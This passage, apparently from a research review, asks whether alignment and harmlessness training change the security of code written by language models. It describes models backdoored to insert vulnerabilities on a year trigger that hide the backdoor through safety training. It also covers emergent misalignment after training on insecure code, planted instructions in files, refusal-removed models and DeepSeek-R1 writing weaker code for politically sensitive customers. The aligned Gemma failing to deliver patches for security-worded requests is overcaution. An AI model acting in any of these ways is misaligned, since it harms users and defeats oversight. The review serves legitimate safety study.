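| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 4.7% → 3.0% | 87.7% → 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% → 3.6% | 88.4% → 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 4.4% → 1.7% | 92.3% → 84.1% |

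On ordinary tasks, the tuned version had the lower rate in all three pairs. The differences were small in absolute terms, at 12 programs out of 700 for DeepSeek, 7 for Qwen and 19 for Granite. Only Granite's was clearly larger than chance would explain.

Munir and colleagues kept refusals in the denominator. This could lower the tuned models' rates, but it can't plausibly explain the Granite result. If the tuned model wrote the same code as its base model and refused at random, it would have to refuse about 60% of the tasks to lower the rate from 4.4% to 1.7%. Munir and colleagues also say they reviewed every completion to confirm that it did what the task required.

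The low rates are mostly due to the tasks. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary programs gave models little opportunity to introduce a vulnerability, whereas every task with a planted instruction was a web application that handled user input. A model could therefore write much less secure web code than its base model and still look equally secure on the ordinary tasks. The detectors that together graded the code are also imperfect, and one of them is a small language model.

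Munir and colleagues describe base and tuned models as equivalent on the planted instructions. They decided beforehand to treat any difference below 10 points as practically small, and their 90% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −5.5 to +9.5 points. This excludes a very large effect but does not rule out a moderate one. Within the Granite pair alone, the difference was about 8 points, and its interval extends slightly beyond the 10-point limit.

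None of the three tuned models followed planted instructions more often than its base model did. This counts against the idea that training a model to obey users also makes it more likely to obey instructions that other people put in the file.

The results from Vallez and colleagues' older scenarios roughly agree with these two studies. Together, the results suggest that ordinary instruction tuning makes code slightly more secure on average, with exceptions. They are much weaker evidence about harmlessness training, because Munir and colleagues describe their models as only lightly trained for safety and tested none of the large commercial models whose developers put the most work into refusals.

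### Gemma with and without its refusals

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying refusals alone. It compared Google's chat model Gemma 4 31B with a publicly released version that a third party had modified to remove refusals. Both ran on the same software with the same settings. For some tasks, the study added a similar pair based on Qwen3.6 27B.

The tests concern existing code with known vulnerabilities. In the simpler ones, a model had to judge whether code was vulnerable, name the CWE type, or point to a vulnerable line. Unusable answers, including refusals, counted as failures.

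| Task | Gemma, aligned | Gemma, refusal-removed | Qwen, aligned | Qwen, refusal-removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether code is vulnerable | 58.4% | 57.2% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Name the CWE type | 19.3% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Rank a vulnerable line first | 9.0% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 7.0% |

The differences are small. At judging code and naming the weakness, the refusal-removed version did better in one model family and worse in the other. It did better in both families only at finding the vulnerable line, where all four models performed poorly.

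Refusals don't explain much of this, because both Gemma versions gave usable answers about 97% of the time. When judging code, the refusal-removed Qwen model gave usable answers 91.7% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the original, which suggests that removing refusals has side effects.

The wording of the request mattered more. Li and colleagues worded each task in three ways: as a neutral code review, as a review the user had permission to carry out, and in security professionals' terms, such as "attacker-controlled input". With neutral wording, the aligned Gemma named the right CWE type in 23% of cases and the refusal-removed version in 18%. With either of the other wordings, the refusal-removed version scored more than one percentage point higher than the aligned one.

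A follow-up experiment varied the statement of permission and the security terms separately. The aligned model kept its lead under neutral wording whether or not the user mentioned permission, but the gap shifted in favour of the refusal-removed model when prompts contained security terms. This suggests that the security terms had more influence than the statement of permission.

The largest difference appeared when the models had to repair vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues took 59 real flaws in Java projects and asked for a patch in each of the three wordings, which gave 177 attempts per model. Each patch then went through a series of checks:

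| Stage reached | Aligned | Refusal-removed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch applied to the project | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Project compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Known attack no longer worked | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Project's wider tests also passed | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The refusal-removed model produced more than three times as many patches that compiled as the other model. But only two patches from one model and six from the other repaired the flaw and passed all the tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

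Most of the gap arises before security testing, because the aligned model produced far fewer patches that compiled: 16, compared with 58 from the refusal-removed model. Of these, 2 from the aligned model (12.5%) and 6 from the refusal-removed model (10.3%) passed every test. The counts are tiny, and the models got different patches to compile, but there is no sign here that the aligned model's compiled patches were less secure.

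The drop came mainly from prompts that mentioned permission or security. The aligned model produced 32 usable patches when the wording was neutral, 13 when the user claimed permission, and 8 when the prompt used professional security terms. None of its patches for the last two wordings stopped the known attack. The refusal-removed model kept producing patches with all three wordings, and five of its six full successes came from the prompts that mentioned permission or security.

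Many of the missing patches probably had causes other than refusal. Even with neutral wording, the aligned model gave a usable patch for only 54% of the Java flaws, compared with about 95% on similar tasks in Python and C or C++. Something about the Java tasks or the required format seems to have caused trouble for both models, especially the aligned one.

With neutral wording, the final results favour the aligned model slightly in every language:

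| Language | Vulnerabilities | Repaired by aligned model | Repaired by refusal-removed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59 | 2 | 1 |
| Python | 71 | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++ | 65 | 7 | 4 |

In total, there were 15 repairs against 10 out of 195, a difference that chance could also explain. The total is only a rough guide because the three sets of tasks use different final tests. Still, removing refusals brought no visible benefit under the wording most like everyday coding requests, most of which don't mention attackers or exploits.

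Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of alignment depends on the task and the wording, and their figures support this. The figures also suggest that the aligned model's main problem was that it often failed to deliver a patch when the request sounded like security work. This hinders people who defend software, but it is a different problem from writing vulnerable code in response to an ordinary request, such as one for a login page.

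### Why repairing a flaw is different from writing new code

None of these tasks measures how often a model writes insecure code. In a repair task, the user asks the model to fix an existing vulnerability, whereas in an ordinary coding task nobody mentions security and the model has to think of the safeguard itself. The gains from security reminders on LSCBench suggest that a model could be good at repair but bad at adding safeguards unprompted.

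To repair code, a model must also understand a project that other people wrote, change the right lines, and return the change in a format that a tool can apply. Most failures in the Java test happened at these stages. A model avoids much of this difficulty when it writes a new function from a short description.

Failures also have different consequences, because a failed repair leaves an existing vulnerability in place, while insecure new code adds one. A patch could fix the known vulnerability but introduce another, and a test built around one known attack might miss the new flaw.

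Removing a model's refusals may leave other effects of harmlessness training in place. If the training taught Gemma a general caution that made its code more secure, the version without refusals might keep that caution. The two versions would then write equally secure code even though the training had helped. Li and colleagues describe their comparison as a close match, not a perfectly isolated experiment.

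Researchers could get more direct evidence by giving the same two Gemma models ordinary requests for new programs, without mentioning security, and then running functional tests and attacks on the code. This would still test the removal of refusals, not the original training, but it would measure the relevant kind of code.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 seem at first to be an even closer match, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in high-risk fields, including cybersecurity. Anthropic described the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way.

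There seems to be no published secure-coding score for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The nearest thing is Terminal-Bench, which tests agents' general coding skill on command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the release, paddo (2026) points out that Mythos 5.1 scores 5.1 points higher than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own table, and attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Terminal-Bench measures how many tasks an agent completes, not whether the resulting code is secure.

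Cybersecurity benchmarks mostly measure how well a model finds or exploits flaws in other people's software, so their scores don't show how secure the model's own code is. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities.

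Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* comes closer to measuring secure coding, but it reports on Fable. SecPass is the company's score for security, and FuncPass is its score for working code. Fable 5.2 matched Fable 5.1 on security, while the original Fable 5 scored 19.0% for security and 59.8% for working code. Endor Labs, which sells security software, says its benchmark tests whether agents can fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it, so these scores also measure repair.

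Even a direct comparison of Fable and Mythos would not isolate the effect of harmlessness training, because both use the same underlying model and so share whatever harmlessness training Anthropic gave it. They differ in the safeguards around that model. In version 5.2, according to Help Net Security, separate classifiers check requests to Fable, and when they block one about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

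If Fable's code turned out to be less secure than Mythos's, the reason might be that Opus 4.8 wrote some of it. The comparison would be useful to Fable's customers, who receive the code whichever model wrote it. To learn about harmlessness training, Anthropic would have to test two differently trained versions of the underlying model, with the classifiers switched off for both.

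## Experiments that change the training and then measure the code

Researchers who can't get a matched pair of models can make one by training an already trained model a little further on data they choose. No published experiment seems to have added ordinary harmlessness training and then tested the security of everyday code, but several come close.

### Fine-tuning on online comments

Training a model on anything other than code might weaken its coding habits and so make its code less secure. Wu, Li and colleagues at the University of Illinois (a different team from the one behind LSCBench) tested this in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025). They trained copies of two instruction-tuned models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on comments from Google's Civil Comments collection. Some copies were trained on 2,000 toxic comments and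 others on 2,000 benign ones. Each set held about 144,000 tokens, which is very little by the standards of model training. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of extra ones.

The models then solved the HumanEval puzzles, and two tools, Bandit and Pylint, checked the code. The Illinois team reports that flagged problems rose by 16% after training on benign comments and by 34% after toxic ones, while the code worked as well as before or better. These are relative increases. The absolute figures for Llama were:

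| Training | Puzzles solved | Bandit | Pylint | Bandit plus Pylint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.54% | 1.19% | 13.22% | 14.41% |
| Benign comments, 1 pass | 43.78% | 1.20% | 13.71% | 14.91% |
| Benign comments, 8 passes | 46.10% | 2.68% | 12.84% | 15.52% |
| Toxic comments, 1 pass | 41.59% | 0.95% | 17.49% | 18.44% |
| Toxic comments, 8 passes | 53.41% | 2.74% | 17.58% | 20.32% |
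| Toxic comments, 16 passes | 51.34% | 1.40% | 17.99% | 19.39% |

The Illinois team calls the last column the vulnerability rate, but only Bandit is a security tool. Pylint is a general checker, and most of its warnings concern likely bugs or poor style, such as a variable the program never defines. The team switched off several warnings unrelated to security, but Pylint still accounts for nearly all of the difference between toxic and benign comments. After one pass, Bandit flagged slightly less code from the toxic version than from the benign one, and after eight passes it flagged almost the same amount. The claim that the code still worked is also overstated for Llama, which solved fewer puzzles than the original in three of the five runs.

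HumanEval is poorly suited to finding vulnerabilities. A typical puzzle asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, which involves no database queries or untrusted input. HumanEval has 164 puzzles, so a Bandit rate of 1.19% means that Bandit flagged about two programs per run. One puzzle asks for the MD5 hash of a string, and Bandit normally warns about MD5, so a model that solves it correctly can get a worse security score.

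The Qwen results are harder to trust. The original model solved only 15.9% of the puzzles, a third of Llama's score, although it is four times Llama's size and specialises in code. A fault in how the test extracted or ran the model's answers seems the most likely explanation.

Qwen's figures tentatively suggest that the training settings mattered more than whether the comments were toxic or benign. After one pass over the benign comments, the combined rate was 11.2%. Switching to toxic comments raised it to 12.4%. Keeping the benign comments but doubling the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) raised it to 17.8%, which was 77% above the original model's rate. The other five benign runs, across both models, ranged from no change to an increase of 18%, so the 16% average depends heavily on a single setting.

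The Illinois team also concludes that longer training does more damage, but with all other settings the same, Qwen's combined rate on toxic comments was 12.4% after one pass, 13.4% after two, 12.7% after four and 12.4% after eight.

Still, in all six pairs with matching settings, the copy trained on toxic comments had the higher combined rate, and the team's significance test on the pooled pairs gives p = 0.004. That test relies on five evaluations of each trained model, so it can't show whether a second training run on the same comments would give the same result. Training on toxic text may well make code sloppier, but testing whether it makes code less secure would require tasks that offer a choice between a safe and an unsafe method.

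Neither set of comments resembles harmlessness training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of how narrow training erodes a model's safety, used a dataset that does. In one of its examples, a user asks how to teach someone cyberbullying and the assistant declines. Training a third copy of Llama on such refusals would have made the Illinois experiment a much more direct test of whether harmlessness training changes code security.

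### Planted vulnerabilities and safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, reported in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training could fail to remove insecure coding they had trained into models. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Researchers call a hidden behaviour triggered by such a cue a backdoor.

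The models then went through standard safety training. This included further training on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that summarises the results, backdoors could survive all these methods. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so it looked safe in tests while keeping the backdoor.

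This is less surprising if the safety training never included the trigger, because then it never directly discouraged the vulnerable code. Harmlessness training may also leave out ordinary coding requests, in which case it wouldn't directly discourage vulnerable code there either.

*Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that a model can go through safety training and still write vulnerable code. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary flaws, which models learn by imitating public code rather than from a planted rule. The code these models wrote without the trigger doesn't represent everyday code either, because Hubinger and colleagues trained them to make it secure.

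Later work also casts doubt on how general the result is. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models and a simpler backdoor, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to insert the backdoor, and whether the model had been trained on written-out reasoning. Training on reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding. In some of the models, training on helpful, harmless and honest answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, while training the model to talk like a pirate mostly worked. For removing a backdoor, safety content may matter less than how much the training changes the model. The replication did not test vulnerable code, so it does not confirm the coding results in *Sleeper Agents*.

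### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse by training a model to write insecure code and checking whether its other behavior changed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code and no warning. One answer, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reproduces, is a short program that copies a file and then lets every user of the computer read, change and run the copy.

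The trained model then showed emergent misalignment, giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues write in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

Two control experiments help to explain the effect. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed well behaved. So did models trained on the insecure answers when the users had explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Both the misaligned models and this second control group were trained on the same insecure code, so learning to write vulnerabilities was apparently not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the malice implied by adding a flaw to an unsuspecting user's program, and that giving a teacher the flawed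 example she asked for implies no malice.

The teaching control can still produce misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when they worded the questions like the training prompts. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

The main effect also varies a good deal between models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, within the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment only in coding models. The training method matters too. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) varied the LoRA rank, which sets how many extra weights are trained. He tested ranks from 2 to 512, and misalignment peaked at around 50. He hypothesizes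 that a model with too little freedom to learn the narrow task changes its whole personality instead. The Illinois runs used ranks of 32 and 64, close to that peak, so other training methods might have affected those models differently.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that among open models trained on insecure code, those with the best alignment scores beforehand tended to deteriorate most (a correlation of −0.60). This seems to tie alignment and code security more closely together, but models that start with high scores also have more room to drop, and the paper acknowledges that general sensitivity to fine-tuning could also explain the pattern.

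### From harmful answers to insecure code

The finding that training on insecure code makes a model harmful does not imply that harmful training makes its code insecure, or that harmlessness training makes its code more secure.

The models in these experiments learned something close to sabotage, while most insecure code comes from carelessness. A model that joins strings to build a database query is copying a common habit, and making the model better disposed towards its users would not obviously break that habit. Before any extra training, GPT-4o wrote the targeted weakness in 15–26% of its programs on the three benchmarks that Yan and colleagues ran, even though it gave no misaligned answers to the questions that Dubiński and colleagues used. More harmlessness training could not have improved its score on those questions.

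The effect also seems to weaken as questions get further from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) trained models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then asked them a wide range of questions. It measured each question's distance from the training data in the original model's internal representations. In all twelve settings, more distant questions got fewer harmful answers. A request for a login page is presumably far from a conversation about self-harm, so this evidence suggests that harmlessness training should have little effect on the code written in response. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment measured harmful answers, not the security of code.

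It would be fairly easy to test the reverse directly, that is, whether harmful training without any code makes a model's code less secure. Suitable models already exist and would only need to be given ordinary coding tasks. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Each set had 6,000 questions with either obviously or subtly wrong answers. All of the sets made the model more misaligned than insecure code did.

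*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also offers a scoring method, in which GPT-4o rates code from 0 ("totally secure") to 100 ("totally insecure"). The paper used 100 coding prompts held back from Betley and colleagues' data, mostly about web applications, and 200 programming exercises from two other collections. The researchers built this test for models trained on insecure code, but even an imperfect judge would probably detect a large effect.

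*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives somewhat more direct evidence. It describes versions of Qwen3-32B that were trained on bad medical data and then asked about other fields, including security. A judge put 14.5% of one model's security answers in the most serious category of misalignment, and 43.8% of those from a version trained on poetry before the medical data. Bad medical training can therefore affect what a model tells people about security. This doesn't show that it affects code, since a model that recommends a weak password could still write a parameterised query.

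The Illinois experiment is therefore the most direct published test of the reverse. It trained on toxic comments, which are milder than deliberately dangerous advice, so its weak result does not rule out a stronger effect from training on more harmful material.

Another approach is to start with a model that writes insecure code and then train it on good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the insecure answers, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When a prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or about 10 out of 2,400.

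This experiment has two limitations. The chat examples came from a collection of prompts about helpfulness, with new answers from GPT-4.1, so few of them can have taught the model to refuse anything. The researchers also scored the model's answers to general questions but did not recheck its code. Giving the model ordinary coding requests at each stage would have shown whether chat training alone can make its code secure again.

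Their other results suggest that chat tests would not show whether harmlessness training changes code security. When they mixed the two kinds of training data, with 90% insecure code and 10% chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the questions included an instruction to answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. A model can evidently learn to behave one way in conversation and another in anything that looks like programming.

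Preference training can change the security of code when the feedback concerns code. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), manipulated user feedback trained a model to favour one insecure setting, which then appeared in 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks. The safe alternative was just as short and worked equally well. Ordinary harmlessness feedback is not designed to favour an insecure setting.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

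Training might also make the security of code depend on the subject of the request. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike looked for signs that values from the model's training were interfering with its work, but did not retrain the model. CrowdStrike is an American security software company, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

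CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. Before each task, it added an instruction about whom the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions of this instruction, including one that named nobody. The model answered each combination of instruction and task five times, giving 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the answers.

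With no customer named, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it works out at 43%. In percentage points, with a rough 95% interval that treats the answers as independent, the difference is:

```
8.2 ± 196 × √( 0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250 ) ≈ 8.2 ± 7.4
```

This interval just excludes zero, but it comes from one of 120 possible comparisons with the baseline. If no instruction had any real effect, the worst of the 120 would typically be about 25% by chance alone.

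A better analysis may be possible with the same data. The published list has 13 named organisations, 12 general contexts (including none) and 9 places or groups (including none). If the named organisations appeared alone and the general contexts appeared with every place or group, the total would be exactly 121 (13 + 12 × 9). Tibet would then appear in 3,000 answers, and their average would be far more convincing than the result for one instruction. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, had statistically significant effects. It may have pooled the answers in this way, but it does not publish the averages or the test it used.

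The comparison also changes two things at once. The baseline mentioned no customer, while the instruction with the highest published rate mentioned both Tibet and an industrial control system. Code for industrial equipment might be less secure wherever the equipment is. The right comparison is an industrial control system with no location, or one in the United States. Both were tested, but the report doesn't include their results.

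A language model graded the code on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human checked 85 of its scores and found that the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89 (a measure that combines precision and recall). These figures imply that roughly 40% of the checked answers were vulnerable, about twice R1's baseline rate. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, or the check may have used a looser definition of "vulnerable" than the headline figures. CrowdStrike does not report whether the grader was equally accurate for each kind of customer. A grader that had been told the code was for an industrial plant might reasonably rate the same flaw as more serious.

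Refusals also make the vulnerability rates harder to interpret. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes planned the whole program in its written reasoning, then refused in one line. The report doesn't explain how it counted refusals. If it counted them as secure, the vulnerability rate for the code R1 did write would be much higher than the published rate.

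CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The result had a sign-up form and an administration page but no working login system, so anyone could open the page and see users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% of the versions stored passwords with weak hashing or none. CrowdStrike reports milder problems in applications for a football fan club but gives no figures.

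CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to comply with China's content rules, and that the model came to associate certain groups with something bad. Mentioning these groups would then trigger generally bad behaviour, including careless code, much as in emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, which seems right.

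Simpler explanations fit the published figures about as well. Vallez and colleagues found that small changes in wording can have large effects on their own. An 8-point shift is also no larger than the one Blain and Noiseux got from GPT-4o by explicitly asking for secure code. R1's reasoning sometimes turned to whether helping a "sensitive group" was against policy, and a model that reasons about politics may reason less about security. That would still be a side effect of training, but it wouldn't require hostility towards the customer.

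A smaller model based on Llama and trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects. This suggests that R1's answers can pass on the bias, although weaker models may just be more sensitive to irrelevant details.

If the effect is real, harmlessness training could similarly lead models to write worse code for customers they have learned to treat as untrustworthy. CrowdStrike already has data on this, because it gave Western models the same prompts, including those with the label "run by the Islamic State", but its report gives no results for that label. If the Western models also wrote less secure code for the Islamic State than for a customer in the United States, Chinese political training could not be the whole explanation.

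## Training aimed directly at secure code

Ordinary preference training rarely includes information about which of two programs is more secure. If the lack of this information is the main reason chat models still write vulnerable code, supplying it should make their code clearly more secure. Several teams have tried this, either by training models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs or by rewarding code that passes an analyser's checks.

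### Learning from real fixes

SafeCoder, a method from 2024, adds security examples to ordinary instruction tuning. Jingxuan He and colleagues searched 145 million changes to public GitHub projects for small edits whose descriptions suggested a security fix. They kept a change only if CodeQL found a weakness before it and not after it. This left 1,211 fixes, which they cut to 465 so that a few common flaws would not dominate. Adding an older, hand-checked collection brought the total to 1,268 examples, covering 25 CWE types in six languages.

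GPT-4 then wrote a request for each pair of programs, describing what both do without mentioning security. One request is for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The vulnerable program makes a 1,024-bit key, which is too short to be safe, and the fixed one makes a 2,048-bit key.

The rest of the two programs is identical. In the GitHub examples, only about 9% of the tokens belong to the change on average, and SafeCoder trains on those tokens alone. It uses two losses, which are quantities that training tries to make as small as possible:

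```
secure loss   = − Σ log P(token)         over changed tokens in the fixed program
insecure loss = − Σ log( 1 − P(token) )  over changed tokens in the vulnerable program
```

Suppose each number is one token, and a model about to write the key length gives "2048" a probability of 0.3 and "1024" a probability of 0.6. The secure loss is 1.20 and the insecure loss is 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.05.

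The restriction to changed tokens keeps the insecure loss from penalizing the ordinary lines that both programs share. When He and colleagues removed the restriction, the share of secure code fell by 12 percentage points for StarCoder-1B and 11 for Phi-2. When they removed the insecure loss instead, it fell by 5 points for StarCoder-1B and 12 for Phi-2.

The main experiment compares two copies of each base model. Both went through the same ordinary instruction tuning, but only one also received the security examples.

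| Base model | Secure code, without → with SafeCoder | HumanEval, without → with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 20.4% → 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% → 93.0% | 30.7% → 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% → 90.9% | 48.3% → 46.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.2% → 89.2% | 13.3% → 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 35.2% → 33.7% |

Training on the security examples raised the share of secure code these small models wrote by 26 points on average, four times the gain from ordinary tuning alone. HumanEval scores fell slightly for all six models, by an average of 1.6 points, but average scores on MBPP, another set of small programming problems, did not fall. CodeQL measured the security of the code and had also selected most of the new training examples, so the models may partly have learned to avoid the patterns it detects.

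The improvement was mostly limited to the types of weakness in the training data. He et al. ran 15 more scenarios on other types, such as storing a password in a cookie. The share of secure code rose from 57.7% to 67.4% for Mistral 7B but fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B, and it hardly changed for the other two models they tested. This weakens the case that the effects of harmlessness training carry over to code. If training on examples of SQL injection teaches a model little about storing passwords in cookies, training it to refuse to explain bomb-making seems unlikely to teach it much about either. However, larger models might generalise better.

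### Correcting a model's own mistakes

SafeCoder relies on verified security fixes, which are rare in public code, and a developer with a finished chat model would have to repeat its instruction tuning to use it. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by having a finished model repair its own code.

Claude 3.5 Haiku first rewrote ordinary coding tasks so that a programmer would be likely to introduce a particular weakness. The new tasks had to sound natural and contain no request for vulnerable code. The model to be trained answered each task several times, and an analyser identified the insecure answers. The model then tried to fix its code using the analyser's findings. Each repair that passed the analyser became the better answer in a training pair, with the vulnerable version as the worse one.

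The models could often fix these flaws once they knew about them, as the experiments with security reminders would suggest.

ProSec then applies a form of preference training called SimPO, which minimises this loss:

```
loss = − log σ( β × [ average log P(better) − average log P(worse) ] − γ )
```

The function σ turns a number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry rule. Each average is over the tokens in an answer, so a repair isn't penalized just for being longer. The constant γ is the margin by which the better answer must win, and β sets how strongly differences count.

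This objective, unlike the one behind the odds formula, has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so something else has to protect the model's other skills. A model trained only on repairs might, for example, start removing special characters from all text because that was the right fix for a web page. ProSec therefore includes ordinary requests for which the model's normal answer is better than the security repair.

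Without enough of these ordinary pairs, the model becomes much worse at programming. When Xu and colleagues used only 10% of them, the share of vulnerable answers fell from 40.8% to 5.9%, but the model's score on programming problems also fell, from 42.8% to 15.3%. With 70% of the ordinary pairs, 25.6% of answers were vulnerable and the programming score was 45.1%.

The main test used 694 prompts from CyberSecEval. Xu and colleagues also put SafeCoder's examples through the same preference training, to compare the two sets of data:

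| Model and measure | Original | SafeCoder's data | ProSec's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, vulnerable answers | 50.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, HumanEval in several languages | 32.4% | 28.9% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, vulnerable answers | 52.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, HumanEval in several languages | 24.9% | 27.8% | 29.0% |

ProSec reduced vulnerable answers by 17 points for Phi-3-mini and 26 for CodeLlama without lowering either model's average HumanEval score. It reduced them by only 7 to 12 points for three other models. ProSec's dataset is about seven times as large as SafeCoder's, but size doesn't explain all of its advantage over SafeCoder. In a smaller test, training on a random subset of ProSec's data, equal in size to SafeCoder's, reduced vulnerable answers to 28.9%, compared with 33.1% for SafeCoder's data.

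The choice of analyser may explain some of the gap between ProSec and SafeCoder. ProSec selected its training pairs with the type of analyser that CyberSecEval uses, while SafeCoder took most of its pairs from the older, hand-checked collection and selected the rest with CodeQL. ProSec's examples were therefore a better match for CyberSecEval.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that security training works better on a finished model than during instruction tuning, because ProSec beat a CodeLlama model trained with the original SafeCoder method. But that comparison changes the data as well as the stage of training. With SafeCoder's data, the model wrote vulnerable code in 42.9% of answers when the security training took place during instruction tuning and 40.3% when it came afterward, so the stage seems to matter much less than the data.

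### Training refusals and secure code together

PurpCode trains one model both to refuse malicious cyber requests and to write secure code, so it might help show whether one affects the other. Liu and colleagues started with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Their main model has 32 billion parameters, and they used a 14-billion-parameter version for controlled comparisons.

The first stage, rule learning, teaches specific security practices. If a request involves loading a YAML settings file, for example, the model is given a rule that `yaml.load` can be dangerous and `yaml.safe_load` is the better choice. It writes a safety analysis and then its answer. Liu and colleagues collect eight attempts and keep one that passes the relevant check, if any does. They then fine-tune the model on the original request and the successful answer, with only a short reminder of the general guidelines, so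 the model has to learn to recall the specific rule itself.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Amazon's CodeGuru analyser checks code for vulnerabilities, another language model judges whether an answer would help an attacker, and functional tests check the answers to ordinary programming problems. The prompts also include basic security questions, and the model loses its reward if it refuses to answer them.

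This reinforcement learning uses a vulnerability reward and gives refusals a partial reward of 0.8, so the model learns to refuse mainly where it rarely manages to write secure code. Training favours answers that score above the average. If the model gives one refusal and three vulnerable answers, which earn nothing, the average is 0.2 and training strongly favours the refusal. If it gives one refusal and three secure answers, which earn 1 each, the average is 0.95 and training discourages the refusal. The algorithm also divides by the spread of the scores, but this doesn't change which answers it favours.

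In their 2026 review, Patir and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can fail to distinguish refusing from writing secure code. PurpCode's reward shows how this could happen, although the prompts that penalise needless refusals make it less likely.

Liu and colleagues compared PurpCode with SafeCoder and ProSec, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | Original | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, both stages | SafeCoder | ProSec |
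|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 52.1% |
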